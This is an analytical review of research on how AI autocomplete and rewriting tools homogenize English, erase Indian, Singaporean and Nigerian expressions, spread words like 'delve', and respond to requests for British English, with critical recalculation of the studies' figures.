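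Kondrup and colleagues also found that more readable answers tended to be less accurate in their health tests but more accurate in mathematics. The health result doesn't show that plain wording causes mistakes, because an answer may score well for covering many details, which also make it harder to read.

The wording of a learner's request could affect the answer. "Use short sentences and no idioms" describes the English the learner wants, whereas "I'm not good at English" describes the learner and leaves the model to infer what they can understand. A learner could also get a full answer first, then ask for a simpler version and check it against the original. Neither approach has been properly tested with learners.

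## What AI rewriting and suggestions do to a writer's own English

AI tools can change a person's English in two ways. Email programs such as Gmail suggest the next few words as someone types. The writer can refuse each suggestion, but it appears before the sentence is finished, so it can affect what the sentence says as well as how it says it. A chatbot can also rewrite a finished text, making dozens of changes at once.

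### Suggestions while writing

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested AI writing suggestions on 118 people, 60 in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, a favorite public figure and a favorite festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen groups of 36 Indians and 29 Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key. The others wrote without suggestions.

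| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier accuracy, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

Suggestions saved the Indians 35% of their time and the Americans 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that the Americans benefited more, because they wrote faster per accepted suggestion. But this measure divides a person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accept, so at the same writing speed, someone who accepts more suggestions scores lower. At 0.4 words a second, a person who accepts two suggestions scores 0.2 and a person who accepts four scores 0.1.

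The researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and measured how similar each Indian text was to each American text on the same topic. The two groups' texts were more alike when both groups wrote with suggestions. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but the increase was smaller.

The size of the increase is more informative than its statistical significance, because the test treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent even though each text appears in dozens of pairs. Text length probably does not explain the increase. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) showed that length can distort such scores, but found little risk in studies that compare groups at a single time with this type of embedding.

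To find out which group's writing had moved to produce the greater similarity, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unaided ones. The Indians moved towards the Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans moved towards the Indians' by 0.12. Both shifts are small. Suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text on average and 42% of the Americans', and this heavier use may explain part of the Indians' larger shift. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the difference in use is itself a finding, because it would also matter outside the experiment.

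### Content and form

Some of the changes were in what people wrote about. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose sushi, but three of the 36 who had suggestions did. The share who wrote about Christmas was nearly the same without suggestions (12.5%) as with them (13.9%), while the share who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

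Writers with and without suggestions also described the same things differently. One unaided writer explained that the family worships the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while an assisted writer called the festival "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Another unaided writer mentioned nutmeg and the Malabar style of cooking in an essay on biryani, while an assisted one praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote these essays, so some of the contrast may come from the writers rather than the suggestions. The assisted Diwali essay did include local details, such as lighting diyas (oil lamps).

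Suggestions also raised the proportion of different words in the Indians' texts to the Americans' level, which hardly changed. The two groups' writing therefore converged even though each Indian text became more varied. Corrected grammar probably doesn't explain the convergence, because the errors flagged by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both groups.

The emails are the best evidence of a change in form, since the task didn't involve anything distinctively Indian or American. Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a writer's country from a text's embedding. On assisted emails it was right 60% of the time, barely better than the 55% it would have scored by labelling every email Indian. The result rests on only 65 emails, and it doesn't show that the emails had become American. One of the most common suggestions was "finds you well", a stock phrase that office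 workers in many countries use, and the researchers did not count American spellings or idioms.

GPT-4o suggested Indian subjects once a writer had typed enough Indian context, but models may be slower to adapt to a writer's grammar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that models favor standard continuations, so an autocomplete tool would probably suggest standard forms to someone writing in African American English.

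### An Indian model and whole drafts

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication, though its team overlaps with that of the first study. It used the same four tasks with 115 Indian writers and added Sarvam-M, a model trained for Indian users. The unaided and GPT-4o groups are exactly the same size as in the first study, so the researchers probably reused those texts. This makes the study an extension of the first experiment rather than an independent check on it.

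A model from India can evidently have much the same effect as an American one. Texts written with GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.559 to unaided Indian writing, and those written with India's Sarvam-M scored 0.575, or 0.578 when the system prompt identified the user as Indian. Without that prompt, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian, and it suggested a barbecue to someone writing about India's Independence Day. With the prompt, all its first suggestions were Indian, but the descriptions stayed generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

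Some tools offer a complete draft instead of a few words at a time. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) studied 175 full-time workers in Japan and the United States. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language, one unaided, one from a direct draft and one from an indirect, apologetic draft. On average, more than 85% of the words in the assisted emails came from the draft.

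Japanese emails lost 3.7 markers of politeness or indirectness per 100 words with the direct draft, and American emails gained 4.9 with the apologetic draft. Drafts closer to each group's usual style changed the count by about 0.5 or less. This pattern is almost inevitable when people keep most of a draft, because a draft that differs more from their own style changes their writing more. But it shows that Americans are also willing to send emails in an unfamiliar style. They may lose less to an American default only because its drafts already resemble their own writing.

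Sakai and colleagues did not compare varieties of English, and they chose drafts that contrasted strongly. They analyzed only people who had asked for both drafts, 97% of the Japanese participants and 64% of the Americans. Some of those who declined said they preferred to write in their own words.

### Polishing a finished text

Navneet and colleagues, who want tools to keep local expressions by default, measured how often models remove them from finished texts. They collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles (601 Indian, 261 Singaporean, 89 Nigerian and 539 American) and listed 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Five small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rewrote every text, and a program searched for the markers before and after the rewriting.

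The researchers score each rewrite with a simple formula:

erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers left in the rewrite) ÷ markers in the original

"Kindly do the needful & revert back" contains three markers: "kindly", "do the needful" and "revert back" (meaning "reply"). If the rewrite keeps only "revert back", the erasure rate is (3 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67. If the rewrite is "Please complete the task and respond", the rate is 1.

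The table shows the results for the prompt "Make this text more professional & grammatically correct". Each marker could be removed up to five times, once by each model.

| Type of marker | Example | Chances | Losses | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Respected Sir" | 990 | 708 | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" | 830 | 467 | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "do the needful" | 1,300 | 482 | 37.1% |
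| All | | 3,120 | 1,657 | 53.1% |

Navneet and colleagues had predicted that politeness formulas would be affected most. These phrases express the relationship between writer and reader, so a model can remove them without changing the message's literal meaning.

The paper's headline figure is an average erasure rate of only 10.26%. This is lower than the 53.1% mainly because it averages the scores of whole texts, whereas the 53.1% counts markers. The headline figure also covers two other prompts, but they lower it only slightly, since the average for the "professional" prompt alone is 11.56%.

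Most of the gap probably comes from texts that had no markers to lose. The formula is undefined for these texts, and Navneet and colleagues say they excluded them. But their averages cover 7,450 rewrites per prompt, the total if five models each rewrote all 1,490 texts. If they scored unmarked texts as zero, the average would drop sharply. For example, suppose only 20 of 100 texts contain markers and each of the 20 loses half of its markers. The average loss is 50% for those 20 texts but 10% for all 100.

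The description of the texts is inconsistent too. Navneet and colleagues say they selected only texts with at least one marker, yet they report 624 markers in 1,490 texts, or 0.42 per text. Even excluding the American texts, the average is only 0.66, so at least 327 of the other 951 texts had no marker. The 53.1% is the more useful result because texts without markers can't affect it.

Average erasure per text under the "professional" prompt also varied by model, from 3.5% for Qwen3 8B to 20.5% for Mistral 7B. But Qwen's rewrites were the least similar in meaning to the originals, so its low erasure rate doesn't necessarily mean it edited more carefully. The researchers tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and larger models may edit differently.

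Rewriting can also remove a marker without putting a distinctly American one in its place, since a word like "please" is ordinary in both British and American English. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, offer better evidence on whether rewriting makes text more American. They trained a classifier to sort academic abstracts by the authors' first language, with British and American English as separate categories. They tested it on 50 abstracts from each of eight groups, before and after GPT-4o rewrote them with prompts that ranged from light proofreading to full rewriting for fluency.

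The evidence that GPT-4o's rewriting removes British features is clearer than the evidence that it adds American ones. Among papers published up to 2015, the classifier recognized 56% of the British abstracts before rewriting and 11% afterwards, while the figure for American abstracts rose from 70% to 77%. The published scores imply that it labeled about 58 of the 400 abstracts American before rewriting and about 114 afterwards. But the number it labeled Korean also rose, from about 47 to 86. GPT-4o is unlikely to have made English abstracts more Korean, so some of the new labels must be mistakes about unfamiliar prose. Among papers from 2023 to 2025, the share of American abstracts that the classifier recognized fell after rewriting, from 80% to 73%.

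### The request for "professional" English

The models in Navneet and colleagues' study were arguably just following instructions, since the prompt asked for a more professional text. A human editor would probably also remove "lah", a particle common in casual Singaporean speech, when turning a post into a business letter. The prompt also asked for correct grammar, so the loss of "discuss about" is unsurprising.

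The prompt did not mention a country or a reader. "Kindly" and "Respected Sir" are already professional in an Indian office. When a model changes "Respected Sir" to "Hello", as some did in the study, it makes the letter less formal, which the writer did not ask for. The new version is more professional only by another country's standards.

Navneet and colleagues provide a partial test, because they also used a more neutral prompt, "Improve the clarity & grammar of this text". Average erasure per text fell from 11.56% to 9.34%, a reduction of 19%, so about four-fifths of the loss remained when the prompt didn't ask for professional English. If the loss per marker also fell by 19%, it would drop from 53% to about 43%. A third prompt, which asked the models to preserve regional expressions, reduced average erasure per text by 29%. The researchers don't break down the neutral prompt's results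 by type of marker, so it is unclear whether more politeness formulas survived.

Even the neutral prompt includes a request for better clarity and grammar, which may lead a model to standardize. Narrower requests seem to limit the changes. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, gave four open models messages in general English. The models changed 3% to 6% of the text when told to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, and 10% to 36%, depending on the model, when told to polish the message. For every 10% of the text that changed, a program trained to rate politeness lost about 8% of its ability to rank the messages as human raters had.

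These results suggest that a user who wants to keep "kindly" should ask for corrections rather than improvements, although Chen and Chen did not test regional expressions. They also cite work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which models made essays more neutral and shifted their meaning in the same direction, even when asked for minimal edits. Asking only for grammar fixes would not protect "discuss about" if the model treats it as an error.

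The reply is also hard to assess because Navneet and colleagues' list contains no American markers. Their 539 American texts therefore can't show how often the same prompts remove phrases such as "touch base" or "y'all". If models removed those just as often, they would be replacing informal or unusual wording of every kind. If American phrases survived more often, that would be much stronger evidence of bias against other Englishes.

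No speakers of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English judged the rewrites. Navneet and colleagues relied on automatic counts and used a language model to assess whether the markers had survived, though they say they plan to ask native speakers later. Speakers might not mind every loss. An Indian manager could welcome "please complete the task" in an email to a client in Texas but find it abrupt in a letter to a director in Mumbai. Speakers might also dislike some attempts to preserve their English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites research in which African American users found AI writing tools alienating both when the tools failed to recognize their English and when they tried to imitate it.

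## Whether English as a whole is becoming more uniform or more American

A model can remove "kindly" from thousands of emails without changing English as a whole, because the writers may go on using the word elsewhere. To find a wider change, researchers have to measure what people publish or say over several years and check that the change began only once chatbots were in use.

English could become more uniform without becoming more American, and vice versa. People often treat the two claims as one. Fortune (2025), for example, goes from research on the word "delve" in YouTube videos to scholars' concern that AI is homogenizing regional Englishes, but the research on "delve" is not evidence of that homogenization.

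### Variety in published writing

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) is the largest study of uniformity, covering more than 880,000 texts. The researchers scored texts for the complexity of their writing and calculated the variance of the scores for each month from 2018. A lower variance means that the texts are more alike in complexity.

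The table shows what happened to the variance in three collections around November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The last column shows whether the share of AI text in earlier months, estimated by the detector Binoculars, helped predict the variance.

| Texts | Before ChatGPT | At its release | Afterwards | AI share helped to predict variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | Falling | No clear change | Fell faster | Yes |
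| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Fell | Yes |
| Local news from Patch | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Fell | No |

The steady fall in variance after 2022 in all three collections is fairly good evidence of growing uniformity. But the abstracts were already becoming more alike, so chatbots can explain only why that decline sped up. Sourati and colleagues also describe an immediate drop at ChatGPT's release, but it was significant only at Patch, an American network of local news sites. Patch is also the only collection where AI use didn't predict the variance. Few reporters could have changed how they wrote within weeks, so something else at the company, such as a new source of articles, may have caused the drop.

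The Reddit prediction is also fragile. It uses the previous 20 months of data, and the collection covers only 24 months after ChatGPT's release. Binoculars is also better at detecting text a model wrote than text a model edited, so it probably misses many people who only used a model to polish a draft.

To test polishing directly, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT. They report that this cut the variance of the scores by 21% to 50%. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, therefore fell by about 11% to 29%.

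The main results cover 12 combinations of model, prompt and collection, with one prompt to rephrase the text and another to correct its syntax and grammar. The variance fell significantly in ten combinations, but it rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. All three models are now old, and newer ones may rewrite differently.

English can vary less in complexity without becoming simpler. Scimex's press notice for the study, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), says that AI use "continued to reduce the complexity of language over time", but the researchers measured how much complexity varied. Academic English may have become more elaborate. Kalay, of Macquarie University in Australia, found that researchers' writing became sharply more sophisticated after ChatGPT, with the largest gains among non-native speakers. If those writers' prose was less sophisticated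 to begin with, such gains would also make papers more alike.

### Clues to the writer

Rewriting also hides some of what a text reveals about its author. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess traits such as age group, gender, political party and personality from people's writing, then applied them to versions rewritten by a language model. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect. For age group, the score fell from 35.1 to 26.0, close to the 24.4 expected from random guessing. For party, it fell from 66.4 to 59.1, compared with 49.0 for random guessing.

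Some of this loss may have occurred because the classifiers were trained only on unedited writing. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might detect other clues. But the errors were not random, as the classifiers more often labeled authors as older, male or Democratic after rewriting.

Nationality and dialect were not among the traits, and the researchers did not count American forms. A British writer's age could become harder to guess even if British spellings such as "colour" were unchanged.

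### AI text on the web

How far such rewriting could change English depends partly on how much published text comes from models. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 490,000 English webpages archived between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest sample of 10,000 pages, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, over a third did.

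False alarms can explain only a little of this. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, when chatbots were very unlikely to have written them, and 9.4% in early 2026. The share on .edu and .gov sites was still around 1% in early 2026. Those addresses belong almost entirely to American institutions, so the low figures don't show whether British or Indian universities and governments publish much AI text.

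Bestvater and colleagues also counted features typical of AI writing in pages published after ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Feature | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| Words such as "delve" and "testament" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

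Use of the words more than doubled overall, but two-thirds of that rise came between the first and second halves of 2023. The earliest sample may have been unusual, since few pages were new enough to include, so the 21% increase after the second half of 2023 is a safer estimate of their spread. In contrast, nearly all the growth in em dashes came after 2024.

These counts suggest that many pages now share the same stylistic features, but the researchers did not measure how similar whole pages are or look for American forms. Of the features they counted, the Oxford comma, the one before "and" in a list, is the closest to an American form. American publishers use it more than British ones do, although it is also the house style of Oxford University Press. The word list includes "emphasizing" but not "emphasising", so a rise in "emphasizing" could mean that people use the word more often or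 that British writers have switched from "s" to "z".

### Chatbot words in speech

Published text can't show whether people's own English has changed, because a model may have supplied the words. Unscripted speech is better evidence. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. The researchers have since extended the study with recordings up to April 2026. They kept only episodes with real back-and-forth between speakers and removed those that a classifier judged to be scripted, which left 737,083 hours of talk.

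A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, since words go in and out of fashion without any help from chatbots. So the researchers built a "synthetic control" for each word, an estimate of how common it would have been without ChatGPT:

1. They listed words that GPT models neither favor nor avoid, and left out close synonyms of the word in question.
2. They chose the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before ChatGPT.
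3. They gave these words weights that added up to 1, so that the weighted average matched the word's past as closely as possible.
4. They continued the average beyond November 2022 and compared it with what speakers did.

Suppose that two comparison words get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and later appear in 1.0% and 1.5% of episodes. The estimate is then 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.5, or 1.2%. If the real word appears in 1.8% of episodes, speakers use it 50% more than expected. (The researchers work with logarithms, which changes the arithmetic slightly.)

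In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above its estimated frequency 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It was about 30% above in education and business podcasts, though the education result fell just short of statistical significance. It was only 9% above in a sample of all categories, and in sports it was 7% below. The increase was therefore concentrated among people who probably read a lot of AI text.

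To test the result, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, and none departed from its estimate as strongly as "delve" did. Of the 36 words that GPT models favored most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so, and only two clearly declined. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates. The favored words showed no acceleration on average at those dates, so an older trend is an unlikely explanation.

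The method still relies on the assumption that ChatGPT did not affect how often people use the comparison words, which nobody can verify. It also counts any episode that contains the word, so hosts who joked about ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" would have added to the total. A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in 22.1 million words of unscripted podcasts, and no clear shift in their synonyms. It also used science and technology podcasts, so it provides little evidence about the wider public.

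An experiment with 496 people shows how chatbot words could get into speech. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one word from a pair, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. The researchers assigned the words at random, so the players' existing preferences can't explain the gap. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary, and most of those attributed it to regional or stylistic variation.

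The same experiment could test Americanization if the players were British and the word pairs were "trousers" and "pants" or "rubbish" and "garbage". The players might pick up "garbage" as easily as "mug", or they might resist it because they know it is American. No such test seems to exist.

### Whether the changes last

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then declined. In the last six months of recordings, it was 15% below its estimate in science and technology and 35% below in the sample of all categories.

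Speakers may have dropped "delve" because it had become a mark of AI writing. Newer models also use it less. When GPT-3.5 edited computer science and other technical abstracts, it raised the odds that one contained "delve" by a factor of about 380. The factor was 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 used the word less than the human authors had. Other words common in AI writing, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common in speech.

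Vocabulary changes that come from one model's quirks can therefore fade within two years. The preference for American spelling might last longer, since models from many developers have shared it and readers are less likely to take "color" as a sign of AI. But the experiment followed people for only minutes and the podcasts can't show spelling, so neither can test this.

### Where "delve" came from

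If Hern's suggestion about "delve" is right, the word spread from African English to Americans through an American chatbot. Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, explains how this could happen. Companies such as OpenAI often have a model's answers rated by workers in countries like Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. Those workers may have preferred a formal Nigerian style.

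*Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) describes another version of the theory, in which models learn from almost the whole internet, so a usage that is ordinary in Nigeria can become widespread without any influence from the workers.

Ugwuanyi's finding that Nigeria and Ghana were not among the heaviest users of "delve" in online news counts against both versions, though less against the first, because workers rating a chatbot might favor more formal words than journalists do. Neither version alone explains the size of the effect, because national varieties can hardly differ by a factor of 380 in their use of an ordinary verb. Something in training must have amplified the word, wherever it came from.

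The later decline in models' use of "delve" suggests that the preference for it came from post-training. By the time of GPT-5, "delve" was more common on the web than before, partly because of chatbots, so a model that simply copied its pretraining text should have used the word more, but GPT-5 used it less. This fits a preference that developers could adjust through ratings and examples. It doesn't show that African workers introduced the preference, so Hern's account remains a conjecture.

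Whatever its origin, "delve" has made some kinds of English more uniform. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* (2025) reports that an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts found increased use of "delve", "underscores" and "showcasing". When an American biologist and a Nigerian biologist both write "delves", their English becomes more alike without becoming more American.

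### American forms before chatbots

American forms were spreading long before 2022. Gonçalves, Loureiro-Porto and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the Americanization of English in Space and Time*, compared pairs such as "colour" and "color" or "lorry" and "truck" in books from 1800 to 2010 and in tweets from 2010 to 2016. They gave each pair a score:

score = (American uses − British uses) ÷ (American uses + British uses)

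A score of 1 means every use is American, and −1 means every use is British. A place where people write "color" 75 times and "colour" 25 times scores (75 − 25) ÷ 100, or 0.5. The researchers left out most words ending in -ize, because that spelling is common in Britain too.

British books became steadily more British for most of the two centuries studied, then turned towards American forms in roughly the last 20 years of the data. That shift began more than 30 years before ChatGPT. American books also changed direction, becoming less distinctively American after the Second World War until some time after 1960.

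In the tweets, American vocabulary was more common than British in most of the 30 countries compared, including Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. The exceptions were Britain, Ireland and India. But the tweets are pooled over the whole period, so they don't show whether each country's vocabulary was changing. People who tweet with their location switched on are also an unusual sample, and autocorrect may have changed some of the words.

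Gonçalves and colleagues credit films and television from the US with spreading American vocabulary, and think schooling protected British spelling. This explanation doesn't fit their own maps well, since they describe spelling as even more American than vocabulary. The cause of the earlier trend is therefore uncertain too, which makes it harder to predict how far the trend would have gone without chatbots.

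Some American spellings are already normal in Britain. YouGov's *Younger Britons are the most likely to use Americanisms* found that about six in ten Britons write "fulfill" and "artifact", while only 12% write "center". If younger Britons, who use American forms the most, keep their spellings as they grow older, these forms will become more common in Britain even without the influence of chatbots.

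### American forms since 2022

*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether AI is Americanizing English. It covers 5.65 million scientific papers from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. The researchers used embeddings of titles and abstracts to measure how similar each paper was to papers from the same field and year by authors based only in the United States. They classed a paper as AI-assisted if it contained at least one word, such as "delve", whose use in the paper's field had at least quadrupled.

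Compared with other papers in the same journal and year, the AI-assisted papers moved closer to American ones by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. The second figure is about an eighth of a standard deviation. There was no such movement between 2021 and 2022. The result was much the same when the researchers compared every paper with American papers from 2021, which ChatGPT could not have affected.

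The shift is real but small, and it may not be a shift towards American English. An embedding captures a paper's subject as well as its style. Similarity in the life sciences fell in 2023, for example, probably because fewer people were writing about COVID-19. Filimonovic and colleagues had no British papers for comparison. If a German chemist's English became more fluent, it would have moved closer to the English in American papers, but it might have moved just as close to the English in British ones. They also excluded papers whose authors all worked in English-speaking countries, which removed the British and Australian writers whose own varieties of English are most at risk.

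Another weakness is how the study detected AI use. When the researchers required two telltale words instead of one, the effect was smaller and did not appear until 2024. If AI was the cause, papers with more signs of AI use should have shown a larger effect, though the stricter rule may also have selected different kinds of papers.

A chatbot habit can be mistaken for an American one, as happened in Britain. In 2025, the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat accused Labour members of reading out speeches written by ChatGPT. According to The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*, his evidence was the phrase "I rise to speak", which he called "an Americanism that we don't use". PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* counted 601 uses of the phrase in Parliament in about eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227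 in 2023.

The figure for 2024 is a poor baseline, because Parliament closed for a general election that summer. Even so, use was 2.6 times as high as in 2023. Chatbots are a likely cause, and the Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many MPs use them for speeches. But the election also brought in hundreds of new members, who may have copied the phrase from one another. Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* notes that members first used the phrase in the Commons almost 200 years ago. The speeches have become more alike, but an old British phrase is weak evidence that they have become more American.

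A search found no study that compares how often American and British forms appear in British, Indian or Australian newspapers, academic papers or student essays before and after 2022. The claim that chatbots are making these Englishes more American is therefore unproven. The models' preference for American forms makes it plausible, but writers or their software may correct the spelling before publication.

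Such a study would need to look at particular countries, because even a strong American default would barely change the overall share of American forms on the web. If 75% of the forms that vary are already American, and models then write a tenth of all text and use American forms 90% of the time, the American share rises only to 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 90, or 76.5%. In a British newspaper where 5% of the forms are American, the same proportion of unedited AI text would raise the share to 13.5%. That change would be easy to detect, even against the slow rise already under way.

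## How well instructions override the default

The simplest way to avoid American English is to ask for another kind. Nayeem and Rafiei tested this by giving their ten models the same 600 questions twice, changing only whether the prompt asked for an answer in "English" or "British English (en-GB)". The table gives the percentage of answers that DiAlign, their scoring method, labeled American.

| Model | Search questions, "English" | Search questions, "British English" | Reddit questions, "English" | Reddit questions, "British English" |
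|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 45.3 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.0 | 51.0 | 75.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7 | 42.3 | 73.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 47.3 | 69.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 45.7 | 68.3 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7 | 41.7 | 73.3 | 40.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.7 | 48.0 | 72.3 | 38.7 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.0 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 67.0 |
| Velvet 2B | 72.9 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 67.7 |
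| Falcon3 7B | 73.7 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 63.3 |

The instruction cut the average American share of the first seven models' answers from 75% to 46% on the search questions, which are more formal, and from 73% to 37% on the Reddit questions. The Reddit answers may have changed more because informal writing offers more chances to sound British. American subject matter doesn't obviously explain the difference, because the two sets had almost the same American share without the instruction.

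StableLM, Velvet and Falcon3 barely changed. Any one of their six small drops could be due to chance, but there were no increases, so the instruction probably had a slight effect. These are the smallest models in the test, and StableLM was also poor at following other instructions. When told to write exactly 50 words, it averaged between 74 and 97.

### How much of the remainder is error

DiAlign sometimes labels British text American, so some of the 34.7% of GPT-4o's answers that it labelled American may have followed the instruction. In the test on 750 American and 750 British news passages, DiAlign had a precision of 90.67% and a recall of 96.25%, but Nayeem and Rafiei do not specify which variety these figures describe.

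If the figures describe American English, DiAlign recognized 96.25% of the American passages, or about 722. Those made up 90.67% of the passages it labeled American, so it also mislabeled about 74 of the 750 British passages, or about 10%, as American. If the figures describe British English, it mislabeled only about 4% of the British passages.

Either error rate can be used to correct the results:

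true American share = (share labeled American − British text mislabeled) ÷ (American text recognized − British text mislabeled)

For GPT-4o on the Reddit questions, the corrected share is (34.7 − 9.9) ÷ (96.25 − 9.9), or 29%, under the first reading and (34.7 − 3.75) ÷ (90.1 − 3.75), or 36%, under the second. On the search questions, it is 41% or 48%. Errors at the rate found in the news test therefore explain only a small part of the remainder.

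DiAlign's error rate could be higher for the models' answers than for the British news passages, whose subject matter may have made them easier to classify. A British person's 50-word explanation of why the sky is blue might contain nothing distinctively British. If DiAlign labeled 35% of such explanations American, GPT-4o's score on the Reddit questions would match a British writer's. Length is probably not a reason for a higher error rate, since the news passages averaged only 25 words, half the length of a typical answer.

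Among GPT-4o's answers to the Reddit questions, those that DiAlign still labeled American had an average of 78% of their weighted evidence on the American side, compared with 82% without the instruction. Most of DiAlign's mistakes on the news passages, by contrast, were close to the 50% line, so some of GPT-4o's answers probably did keep American phrasing, either by default or because of their subject.

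The test also can't show whether British English lasts through a long answer, because every answer longer than 135 words came from StableLM, which hardly responded to the British instruction. GPT-4o never wrote more than 56 words. With the instruction, the average American score was 47% for answers of up to 50 words and 61% for those of more than 150, but this difference could be due to the model rather than the length.

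### Asking a model to keep local phrases

An editing tool has a different task, because the writer has already supplied the local forms and the model only has to leave them alone. Navneet and colleagues measured how often models remove markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Their third prompt told the models to "Improve clarity & grammar while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions".

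Average erasure per text fell from 0.116 with the "more professional" prompt to 0.082 with the prompt to preserve regional expressions, a 29% reduction. But the preservation prompt also drops the word "professional". The neutral prompt, which asks only for better clarity and grammar, lowered erasure to 0.093, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from no longer asking for professional English. The request to preserve regional expressions reduced erasure by only a further 12%.

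With the first prompt, models removed 53% of all markers. If that figure also fell by 29%, they would still remove about 38% of the markers when asked to keep them.

Some of the surviving markers may have lost their meaning. In many Indian offices, "kindly" shows respect for someone senior, but a model can keep the word and rewrite the rest of the message so that "kindly" reads as ordinary politeness. Navneet and colleagues call this false preservation. In Mistral 7B's rewrites, it rose from 8% to 23% with the preservation prompt, while removal fell by 19%. If both changes are in percentage points, most of the apparent gain came from phrases that kept their wording but lost their meaning. But whether a "kindly" has lost its force is a matter of judgment, and no Indian readers took part in the study.

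The researchers also tried two methods that don't rely on the model obeying a request. The first tagged the markers in the original and constrained the model to copy them as it wrote. On 200 texts, this reduced erasure by 47% and changed the similarity in meaning to the original by at most 2%. A strict rule to copy every marker should have eliminated erasure, so the constraint must have been looser or missed some markers.

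The second method generated five rewrites and chose the one with the highest score:

score = similarity in meaning − 0.3 × erasure rate

Suppose one rewrite has a similarity of 0.80 but loses two of three markers, and another has a similarity of 0.75 and keeps all three. The first scores 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.67, or 0.60, and the second scores 0.75, so the program picks the second. Selecting rewrites this way reduced erasure by 31%. Some reduction was almost guaranteed, because the program selected rewrites partly on the same measure the researchers used to judge them.

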